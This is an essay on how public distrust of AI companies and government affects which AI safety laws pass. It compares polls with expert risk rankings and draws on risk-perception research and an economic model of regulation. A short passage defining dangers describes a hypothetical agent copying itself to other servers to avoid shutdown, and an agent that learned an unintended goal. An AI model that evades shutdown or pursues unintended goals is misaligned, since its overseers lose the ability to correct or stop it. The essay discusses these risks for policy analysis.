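# How Public Distrust Shapes Which AI Safety Measures Become Law

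## Public distrust, expert priorities and the making of law

Public distrust of artificial intelligence now helps shape the law. Polls in the United States and Britain find that more people are worried than hopeful about AI, and that most want governments to regulate it. Legislatures have begun to do so. Experts on AI risk have their own list of dangers, including some the public has never seen happen. They disagree with one another and with the public about whether the new laws address the most important dangers.

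The disagreement matters because legislative time is short. Lawmakers in the American states introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Suppose a state senate committee has time for one more AI bill before the session ends. It could take up a bill that requires chatbots to remind children they are not talking to a person, or one that requires developers of the most powerful models to explain how they would stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. A parent whose child came to harm, a biosecurity specialist and a company lobbyist would give the committee different advice, and its choice would depend on whose fears it takes most seriously.

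In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 14 new state laws that year on companion chatbots, AI systems designed to hold personal, humanlike conversations over time. Over the same months, only Illinois came close to enacting a new frontier safety law. Frontier safety laws place duties on the developers of frontier models in order to prevent catastrophic harm. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and statutes usually define them by the computing power used in training. The chatbot laws are visible-harm laws, which legislatures pass in response to something people have already seen, such as fake intimate images or a chatbot's part in a child's death.

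The fourteen-to-one comparison is weaker than it looks, because one large state can set the rule for a whole industry. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described the Illinois bill in roughly those terms when endorsing it, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups.

### Distrust, worry and salience

Distrust here means low confidence in AI systems, in the companies that build them, or in the governments meant to regulate them. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research, shows why it helps to distinguish these. In Britain in May 2023, only 18% of adults had confidence that technology companies would develop AI responsibly, while 68% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively.

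People who distrust companies have a reason to want a law, but if they also distrust government, they have reason to doubt that the law will work. They might well prefer a flat ban or a right to sue over a system that leaves the judgement to officials. So even where distrust creates demand for legislation, it may favour some kinds of law over others.

Worry also differs from salience, which is how readily an issue comes to people's minds and how much it affects their vote. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) asked senior congressional staff what would matter most to voters in that year's midterm elections. Of those staff, 6% put AI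 or data centres in their top three, and 93% put the cost of living there.

Politicians risk little by ignoring a worry with low salience. People who care intensely about the issue then have more influence over the law, whether they are an industry, a victims' group or a party leader. But salience can change quickly. Gizmodo reported on a survey in which AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other. In the discussion of The Argument's poll, one participant feared that it would take a crisis to make the issue count.

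### Which experts

"What experts think" has no single answer, because at least three groups go by that name.

AI researchers work on many kinds of systems, from translation software to medical imaging. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues contacted almost 100,000 people who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Asked what worried them most, about 11% of respondents named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 4% named alignment and control, and 3% existential risk. When respondents chose from a list of harms, their top three matched those of the British public: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public and speculate less about future ones. If legislatures should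 be guided by this broad group of experts, then focusing on deepfakes is a reasonable choice.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half of them answered 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because he thought the questions assumed the doomsayers' point of view. His objection has some force, but the two surveys do not contradict each other. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still name disinformation as the top worry, much as voters can think extinction likely and vote based on grocery prices. Both surveys also predate the far more capable models of 2026.

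AI risk specialists are the wider group of experts in AI safety, security, governance and policy whom researchers ask to rank AI risks. In the largest recent exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts rated dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information as the most severe risks over the following five years. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident.

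Alignment researchers are a small subset of AI researchers who study how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. Good surveys of them are scarce. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people. Roughly ten were safety researchers, most of whom were recruited through a single fellowship. The safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for industry staff. A third of the whole sample had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. Field infers that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. That may be true, but people who already fear catastrophe are also the most likely to take up alignment research, and a one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because the safety group was so small,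 the results indicate the direction of the gap but give a poor estimate of its size.

### Four dangers

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives a harmless example. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, where the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location rather than to collect the coin, and its behaviour during training had not revealed the difference.

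Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing might copy itself to other servers before its operators can shut it down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes slower cases in which people passively cede control, as an electricity company might if it let software run the grid for so long that no employee could take over. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but a misaligned system that somebody can still switch off does not meet the definition.

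In catastrophic misuse, an AI system follows the instructions of a user who wants to cause mass harm. For example, a person with no laboratory training might get working instructions for making a pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice in this way.

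AI can concentrate power even if no system is faulty and no criminal is involved. For example, a few people could run a government through AI agents instead of depending on thousands of officials and police officers, any of whom could refuse an unlawful order. Saeri and colleagues define the risk more broadly, to include wealth and benefits that flow to the owners of powerful systems.

All four become catastrophic risks when they threaten mass death or very large-scale damage. Saeri and colleagues chose a threshold of more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democratic institutions. Each statute sets its own threshold, and a lower one can cover more events.

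Victims of fake intimate images can testify to the harm, but evidence about loss of control is less direct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used material from before December 2025, had to rely largely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory to assess that risk. It calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because lawmakers who act early may choose useless or harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

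### What a law can require

Most AI laws combine a few standard measures.

| Measure | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes a company tell users or the public something | Warnings that a chatbot is not human |
| Prohibition | Forbids a product or a use | Bans on AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented |
| Safety framework | Makes a developer adopt a written plan for managing severe risks | Laws of 2025 in California and New York |
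| Incident report | Makes a developer notify a regulator of dangerous events | The same two laws |
| Outside audit | Makes a developer submit to checks by a third party | Illinois, from 2028 |
| Liability | Makes a company pay for harm it causes | A bill in Missouri |
| Power to block a release | Lets a government delay or forbid the launch of a model | Federal delays of new models on national-security grounds |
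| Moratorium | Stops an activity for a time | Pauses on data-centre construction in dozens of cities |

The measures differ greatly in what they require of a developer. A company can comply with a disclosure rule without changing its model. Companies write their own safety frameworks, and 12 published or updated one in 2025, mostly without a legal requirement to do so. How much a legal duty adds depends on who is allowed to judge the framework. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its framework will pass a company that followed a weak one.

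Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it pays out only after the harm, and no company could compensate for a million deaths. Incident reports also come after the event, though reporting a near miss can prevent a later incident. A power to block releases applies before the public can use a model, but it requires the most from government, which must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Legislators can also pass supporting rules without the measures they were designed to support. Brennen notes that Connecticut took only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York approach and left out the risk assessments and incident reports.

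### How a bill passes, and where it stops

After a member of Congress introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether to take it up. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, so a chair can end a proposal by doing nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). If the chair does act, the committee may hold a hearing and then a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments and can replace the entire text. In the House, majority leaders generally choose which bills reach a vote of the full chamber. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster, or prolong debate to prevent a vote, and it usually takes three-fifths of senators to stop them. Both chambers must then agree on identical wording, which means more bargaining, and the President can veto the result, which Congress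 can override only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. State bills follow a similar process. A California committee can hold a bill in a "suspense file" until a later hearing, according to the California Energy Commission, and only a fraction of bills reach the floor, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*. At nearly every stage, opponents can accept a weaker version of a bill instead of blocking it.

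State laws also face preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. This power comes from the constitutional clause that makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains that Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer that intention from a statute's structure and purpose. A federal moratorium on state AI laws differs in that it suspends the states' authority for a time and need not put a federal standard in its place. The Center for American Progress (2025), a progressive think tank that opposes both approaches, expects either kind of proposal to need 60 Senate votes unless it can be included in a budget bill under special rules.

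The threat of federal preemption can affect state bills before any preemption law exists. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, while the administration let states go ahead with chatbot rules that protect children. Counting only enacted laws would make the outcome in Tennessee look like a lack of interest in catastrophic risk.

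### Three arguments about distrust

According to the misdirection argument, public fear steers lawmakers towards lesser risks. Bills about harms that voters can see use up the hearings, staff time and willingness to regulate that are needed to address catastrophic risks.

According to the political-support argument, public distrust supplies the votes that serious safety laws need. Few voters could define misalignment, but legislators who know that voters distrust AI companies can impose duties on them without much fear of losing their seats.

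According to the democratic argument, the public's priorities should guide AI law. The people who will live with the harms have the right to decide which harms to address first, and they may reject experts' advice on how to rank them.

Evidence can decide between the first two accounts more easily than it can settle the third. If fear misdirects lawmakers, bills on visible harms would displace frontier safety bills, and legislatures busy with chatbots would neglect catastrophic risk. If distrust lends support to frontier safety bills, the same legislatures would tend to pass both kinds, and frontier bills would gain ground as AI becomes more salient. Either account fails if lobbying or presidential pressure decides the outcome regardless of public opinion. The third account, the democratic argument, is mainly about legitimacy, but it matters much less in practice if voters and specialists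 want the same laws. All three depend on what the statutes say, since a law passed because of distrust of AI companies may still contain nothing that would catch a misaligned model.

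## The argument that public fear steers lawmakers to lesser risks

Psychologists and legal scholars developed the misdirection argument before modern AI, between the 1970s and the early 2000s, mostly while studying nuclear power, pesticides and toxic waste. They found that people judge dangers by much more than expected deaths, and they argued that elected governments follow the public's judgement. If both claims hold, a legislature will put too much effort into frightening or familiar risks and too little into large ones that nobody can picture.

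### What makes a hazard seem risky

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked three groups of laypeople and one group of experts to rate the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies, including vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a community club. As the psychologists explain in *Rating the Risks*, participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky.

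The League members and the students rated nuclear power as the greatest risk. The experts thought it much less risky, and they rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the laypeople did. The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings matched these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. The laypeople's ratings matched the estimates only moderately.

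To find out what else laypeople had in mind, the researchers asked all four groups to rate each hazard on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether they can control it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together. For example, people usually thought voluntary risks were also controllable and well known. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few dimensions and scores each item on them. Two dimensions were enough to represent all nine characteristics. Psychologists now usually call them "dread", which is high for uncontrollable hazards that could kill many people at once, and "unknown", which is high for new and poorly understood hazards whose effects come late. They call this way of studying perceived risk the psychometric paradigm.

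Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable characteristic. Across all 30 hazards, the researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from how much dread a hazard inspired, how likely a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths people expected in normal and disastrous years. None of the nine characteristics was related to the experts' ratings.

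Laypeople also expected far worse disasters. Almost 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, while the official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The comparison is a little unfair to the public because "prompt" deaths exclude people who would die of cancer years later.

### Feelings, probabilities and memories

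The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky something is by how much they like or dislike it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses it in *Probability Neglect* (2002), arguing that people who dislike nuclear power overreact to its dangers, while people who like alcohol or herbal cures barely think about the dangers of these products. Similarly, a parent who is repelled by the idea of a chatbot friend might judge it dangerous before seeing any evidence.

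Probability neglect is the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein's best evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. Probability mattered much less when the outcome was frightening, as the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance.

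Sunstein's own experiment was less clear. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk raised the average payment by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it gruesomely. He had expected a smaller rise with the gruesome description, but the difference was not statistically significant, and he calls the result inconclusive. Both experiments also used hypothetical payments, which may be a poor guide to what people demand from a government. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that governments neglect probability in the same way because they respond to public pressure.

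People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Sunstein notes that purchases of earthquake insurance rise just after an earthquake, then fall as memories fade. The shortcut therefore leads governments to control small, memorable risks too strictly and to do too little about large risks that bring no examples to mind. The second mistake matters more for AI, since nobody can remember an AI system causing mass death.

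### How fear spread at Love Canal

Kuran and Sunstein (1999) explain in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* how these individual habits can spread through a society and into its laws. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside an old canal that a chemical company had filled with more than 21,000 tons of waste.

The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began to report that residents feared for their health. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said the contamination was not threatening, but the residents could not interpret the technical data, so they relied on what their neighbours believed. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade, in which each person who accepts a belief gives the next person another reason to accept it.

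A reputational cascade followed, in which people go along with a belief to avoid disapproval. Anyone who questioned the alarming health studies risked being accused of joining a cover-up, so doubters had good reason to keep quiet. Lois Gibbs, who led the homeowners' association, kept the story in the news, at one point by taking coffins to the state capitol. Kuran and Sunstein call people like her availability entrepreneurs. More coverage made the danger easier to imagine, which made it seem more likely.

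Politicians then responded. New York's governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and in 1980 President Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more. A panel the governor had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this made no noticeable difference. Later that year, Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein thought the evidence available in 1999 did not prove that Love Canal had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

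The EPA had started drafting a law on waste sites before the news coverage began, so the panic helped pass a law that officials already wanted. This weakens the lesson, as does Kuran and Sunstein's acceptance that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems that people have neglected for years. One dramatic case also cannot show how often cascades do harm, and Kuran and Sunstein joke that they are exploiting their readers' own reliance on vivid examples by opening with it.

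### What the EPA learned about its own priorities

Better evidence came from the EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), for which about 75 of the agency's managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to buildings. Richard Morgenstern, who directed the agency's policy analysis office, describes the method and results in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). In the EPA Journal (1987), task force member Frederick Allen compared the rankings with opinion polls from 1984–86.

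| Problem | Risk according to EPA experts | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Pesticide residues on food | High or medium overall | Medium | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' estimates of risk. The public ranked global warming last among the 15 problems. Allen thought this was because its effects were far in the future and hard to imagine, its causes were too diffuse to provide a "scapegoat", and few people knew much about it. People worried more about hazardous waste. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought any toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten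 them. Most of the concern must have come from something other than a sense of personal danger, probably news coverage.

The study does not prove that public fear set the agency's priorities. Congress had written most of those priorities into statutes, and federal clean-ups could themselves have made people more worried about waste. The experts measured only the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem might have looked small because the agency had worked hard on it. Morgenstern accepts this for industrial water pollution but notes that the risks from hazardous waste looked low even without a long history of effort. The experts also had to fill large gaps in the data with their own judgement, and they deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary or fairly distributed, which the public cares about.

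### Breyer's vicious circle

In 1993 Stephen Breyer, a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, published *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, a book on why such mismatches last. According to Todd Zubler's 1994 review, Breyer thought that the public, Congress and regulators were making one another's mistakes worse. In his account, the public overestimates certain risks and demands action, and Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws. Regulators must then apply these laws where the science is uncertain, so their decisions rest on assumptions that look arbitrary. People trust the regulators less as a result, interest groups can plausibly claim that the rules are too weak, and Congress comes under pressure to tighten them again.

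Breyer gave examples of what this can cost. At one waste dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million was spent making the soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although no children were eating it. One aviation rule cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one hazardous waste rule cost $4.2 billion per life saved. Breyer also thought the choice of which risks to regulate was nearly random. He cited a 1990 study by the EPA Science Advisory Board, whose committee of 39 scientists and other experts had reviewed *Unfinished Business*. The public worried about industrial pollution of rivers but very little about radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, while the experts ranked radon as the greater risk.

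Breyer proposed a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies. At Breyer's confirmation hearings, Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". The book is about regulators who go too far in reducing small risks, but the same cycle could affect a legislature that tightened its chatbot rules every year. In Breyer's account, bad regulation is a cause of distrust as well as a result of it, unlike in the simplest version of the misdirection argument.

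### A legislature with ten units of attention

An example with invented numbers shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a legislature can give AI ten units of attention in one session, where a unit is a fixed amount of hearings, staff time and debate. It has to divide those units among three risks. The expected harm of each risk is its probability in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do.

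| Risk (all numbers invented) | Share of salience | Yearly probability | Damage | Expected harm | Units by salience | Units by expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that harm children | 50% | Certain | 200 | 200 | 5 | 2 |
| Fake intimate images | 40% | Certain | 100 | 100 | 4 | 1 |
| Pandemic started with AI's help | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 700,000 | 700 | 1 | 7 |

A legislature would give the pandemic seven units if it followed expected harm, but only one if it followed salience. This example illustrates the misdirection argument. The other two harms are real and certain to happen, so the mistake does not require anyone to panic about an imaginary danger.

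But the result depends heavily on the pandemic's probability. If it were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would fall to 70, and the three risks would warrant about 5.4, 2.7 and 1.9 units, which is close to the allocation that salience produced. There is no record of past AI disasters from which a legislator could determine which of the two probabilities is right.

The example also leaves out how much good each unit of attention would do. Morgenstern made the same criticism of the EPA study, which compared the size of risks but not the cost of reducing them. He suspected that the first efforts on a neglected problem are usually the most productive. If that is true of AI, it strengthens the case for moving some attention to the pandemic. Finally, the example holds total attention fixed. If public anger about chatbots led the legislature to give AI twenty units, the pandemic would get two units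 even under the salience rule, twice as many as before.

### How people apply the argument to AI

People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who oppose AI regulation both use these ideas, but they want different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about misaligned AI, argued in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008) that, because of the availability heuristic, people who have experienced only small hazards tend to treat them as an upper limit on how bad things can get. If he is right, legislators who have dealt with deepfakes and chatbot scandals will prepare for more of the same.

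The legal scholars Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) raise a milder concern in *Mapping AI Policy*. They point out that bills on deepfakes, biased decision systems and rogue AI all get the same label, "AI legislation", and say that lawmakers without a clear goal "risk being overwhelmed by the consequences of AI". Their concern is confusion rather than fear, but confusion could have a similar effect, since a confused legislator may take up whatever is in the news.

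Critics of regulation make the point about fear more directly. The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, wrote that fears about AI had "reached the point of a moral panic" and that they often came from job worries or from "existential dread inspired by science fiction scenarios". R Street's *AI Policy Contagion*, from another think tank that favours light regulation, describes "fear-based regulation" spreading from state to state. That resembles an informational cascade, in which each state treats its neighbour's law as evidence that it needs one too. But states also copy laws that work, and the spread of a bill does not show which is happening.

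Yudkowsky's reasoning supports shifting lawmakers' attention from lesser risks to catastrophic ones. Cato's criticism covers catastrophic risks as well, so it supports fewer laws on both. The psychological research cannot settle this dispute, because it gives reasons to think that fear is a poor measure of a risk's size but does not estimate the size of any AI risk.

Chatbots also differ from Love Canal in that even a critic of rushed regulation agrees that the harm to children is real. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, counts nearly 100 state bills specifically about chatbots and urges lawmakers to "resist the urge to rush to regulate". Yet it accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules. Anyone who calls the chatbot laws a distraction therefore has to argue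 that other dangers are larger.

### Is dread a mistake?

The most serious objection comes from the psychometric research. An AI catastrophe would be involuntary, unfamiliar, hard to control and possibly fatal to a great many people. Nuclear power had the same features, and the public wanted more protection from it than experts thought necessary. If dread drives demand for laws, we would expect voters to press for laws against AI catastrophe, perhaps more than experts do. This dread may also be reasonable, since a society can recover from many small accidents but perhaps not from one very large one. Slovic has defended lay judgements of risk on related grounds.

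In a partial reply, Sunstein agrees that people have good reasons to care about some things that death counts leave out, such as whether a risk falls mainly on the poor. But he thinks most disagreements between the public and experts have a simpler cause: experts pay attention to probability and frightened people do not. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, answer that decisions about risk also endorse one contested vision of society over another, and that expert cost-benefit analysis obscures this.

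Sunstein's reply also works less well for AI than for arsenic or air travel, because he makes an exception for cases where nobody can assign a probability, in which people "might do well to focus on the worst case". Loss of control over an advanced AI system is arguably such a case. Someone who uses the misdirection argument to defend frontier safety laws therefore cannot dismiss the public's dread as irrational and then ask legislators to act on a catastrophe whose probability is unknown.

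Proponents of the argument can still argue that the public's dread is reasonable but has too little influence, because people have no AI catastrophe to remember. That would explain the gap between worry and salience in the poll for The Argument, and the public's low ranking of global warming in the 1980s. This version of the argument relies on availability and doesn't assume that dread is a mistake.

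The argument also implies that lawmakers' neglect of catastrophic AI risk could end suddenly. Unlike global warming, which had no obvious culprit, AI has a handful of well-known companies that voters already distrust, much as Love Canal had a chemical company. But AI catastrophe lacks a memorable event. Congress passed Superfund about two years after Love Canal became national news, and the EPA had already been working on a draft. After an AI disaster, legislators would probably also turn to existing bills, so the quality of frontier safety bills matters even in years when they have no chance of passing.

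## The argument that public distrust gets safety laws passed

According to the political-support argument, distrust of AI companies can win votes for frontier safety bills even if few people understand catastrophic risk. A voter who has never heard of misalignment may still doubt that a company will put safety before profit, and may want someone outside the company to check. Specialists can then write the bill and rely on public pressure to get it passed.

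Several advocates act on this argument. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group founded in 2023, commissions polls to show politicians that voters want AI regulated. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks, published a poll alongside its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental work. California State Senator Scott Wiener and New York Assembly member Alex Bores have both cited public support when defending the frontier AI safety bills they sponsored.

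One difficulty with this argument is that most Americans also distrust the government that would enforce such laws. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the federal government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so at least a quarter of adults must distrust both the government and companies.

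### Why people might want a regulator they distrust

*Regulation and Distrust*, a 2010 paper by Aghion, Algan and two other economists, offers an explanation based on a model of a society in which some people are honest and others are not.

In the model, families first decide whether to raise honest or dishonest children. Each person then learns how much they could produce by running a business, an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. They can instead do routine work, which produces nothing and harms nobody. An honest person's business does no harm, but a dishonest person's business does harm worth *e* to society, for example through pollution. *e* is assumed to be greater than 1, so this harm always exceeds what the business produces.

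Next, the society votes on whether to regulate entry into business. Officials come from the same population, so they are as likely to be dishonest as anyone else, and they cannot tell which applicants are honest. Honest officials refuse every application, while dishonest ones grant permission for a bribe, which only dishonest applicants will pay. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, because a higher one would deter too many applicants and a lower one would earn too little from each.

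Let *d* be the share of people who are dishonest. Without regulation, everyone goes into business and produces 1/2 on average, while the dishonest businesses do their harm. Leaving out a tiny bonus that the economists give to honest producers, the total value to society is:

Value without regulation = 1/2 − *ed*

With regulation, a business opens only if a dishonest applicant meets a dishonest official, which has a probability of *d*². The applicant must also be productive enough to afford the bribe, which is true half of the time. Businesses that pass this test produce 3/4 on average, so the total is:

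Value with regulation = (*d*²/2) × (3/4 − *e*)

The table below shows the results when *e* is 2.

| Share of people who are dishonest | Value without regulation | Value with regulation | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.30 | −0.01 | No regulation |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | Regulation |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 | Regulation |

The vote shifts to regulation when about 27% of people are dishonest. At 50%, half of the officials take bribes and everybody knows it, but regulation still stops three-quarters of the harmful businesses. Aghion and colleagues write, "Government is bad, but business is worse." People would like more control, since a ban with no exemptions for sale would raise the total to 0.

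Corruption hardly reduces the demand for regulation in this example. If officials could enforce a perfect ban, people would vote for it once 25% of the population was dishonest, only slightly earlier than they would with corrupt officials. The size of the harm matters much more. If *e* were 10 instead of 2, people would vote for regulation once about 5% were dishonest. This helps the political-support argument, because an AI catastrophe would be a very large harm. Voters would only need to believe that a few AI companies might be reckless.

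In the model, regulation can also sustain distrust. Dishonest people earn bribes under regulation, so families have a reason to raise dishonest children, whose dishonesty gives everyone a reason to keep the regulation. A society therefore tends to end up either honest and unregulated or dishonest and heavily regulated. Breyer's vicious circle is similar, but it runs on bad rules instead of bribes.

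The model fits AI poorly in one important respect. Its regulators do good because they refuse most applications, and a refusal is always safe. A real AI regulator might approve nearly everything because its staff could not tell a dangerous AI system from a safe one. Regulation would then stop few harmful products, and people who distrusted the regulator's competence would have good reason to oppose paying for regulation.

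### Evidence from outside AI

The economists tested their model with the World Values Survey, which records whether people trust others. Across 57 countries, distrust explained about a third of the variation in regulation, measured by the number of official steps needed to open a business. Nordic and English-speaking countries had high trust and few steps, while Mediterranean, Latin American and African countries typically had low trust and many steps. The pattern was the same for distrust of companies and of civil servants. The correlation did not hold within the group of poor countries, where some former communist countries had high distrust but light regulation.

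Individual answers are more useful here because they show what people wanted as well as what governments did. People who distrusted major companies were about 0.2 points more supportive, on a ten-point scale, of government taking more responsibility for providing for people. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. In former communist countries, people who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, compared with 3 points for people who distrusted the government.

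These results suggest that people who distrust officials do not usually turn against government control. The effects are small, though, and Aghion and colleagues accept that the evidence does not prove that distrust causes demand for regulation. Their main measure of regulation also counts paperwork. A country could make an entrepreneur complete fifteen steps without making anyone safer, so the study gives no reason to expect that laws passed out of distrust will be good.

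### Whether distrust predicts support for AI laws

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. People who trusted AI companies less were more likely to support slowing AI development and, by a smaller margin, banning some advanced forms of it, as would be expected if distrust builds political support for safety laws.

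When the researchers adjusted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI fell by about half, and the link between trust and support for bans disappeared. Perceived danger was the strongest predictor of support for both measures. Distrust of companies may lead people to see AI as more dangerous, or fear of AI may lead them to distrust the companies that build it. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

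Bullock and colleagues also found that people with more trust in government were more supportive of both measures, which seems to conflict with the economists' model. But two of their three questions about trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI. On the third, which asked directly about trust, people who trusted governments tended to be less supportive, at least before any adjustment for their other views. So people may want regulation more when they think government is capable of regulating, even if they do not trust it.

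A larger study seems to give the argument less support. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as a risk agreed more strongly that it "requires regulation" than people who saw it as an opportunity, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference in the main analysis. If anything, people who trusted the firms supported regulation slightly more, although the argument implies they would support it less.

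The wording of the question probably explains much of this. It didn't specify how strict the regulation would be or who would write it, so someone who trusts AI companies could agree while imagining rules that the companies like. Support was also high in every country, averaging 5.3 out of 7, which left limited room for distrust to raise it. And because the analysis adjusted for perceived risk, it would have missed any effect that distrust has by making AI seem riskier.

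Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, faced a similar problem with a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. About 90% said there should be legal requirements for AI, so there was little disagreement to explain. Their analysis also did not measure trust in companies or regulators, so it cannot test the argument directly.

It does show that the results depend heavily on which question people are asked. The researchers used a Bayesian network, a statistical model that links answers when one helps to predict another, to calculate how much of the variation in each answer could be explained by the others. Fear that AI would become uncontrollable explained only 0.4% of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements, but 88% of the variation in how strict they thought the European Union's planned AI rules were. Among people who strongly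 held this fear, 48% thought the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected it.

About three-quarters of the respondents had never heard of the EU rules, so their answers probably reflect a general wish for tougher or lighter regulation. Those answers are still useful because legislators often have to decide how strict a law should be after they have agreed to pass one, and fear of losing control of AI seems much more relevant to that decision.

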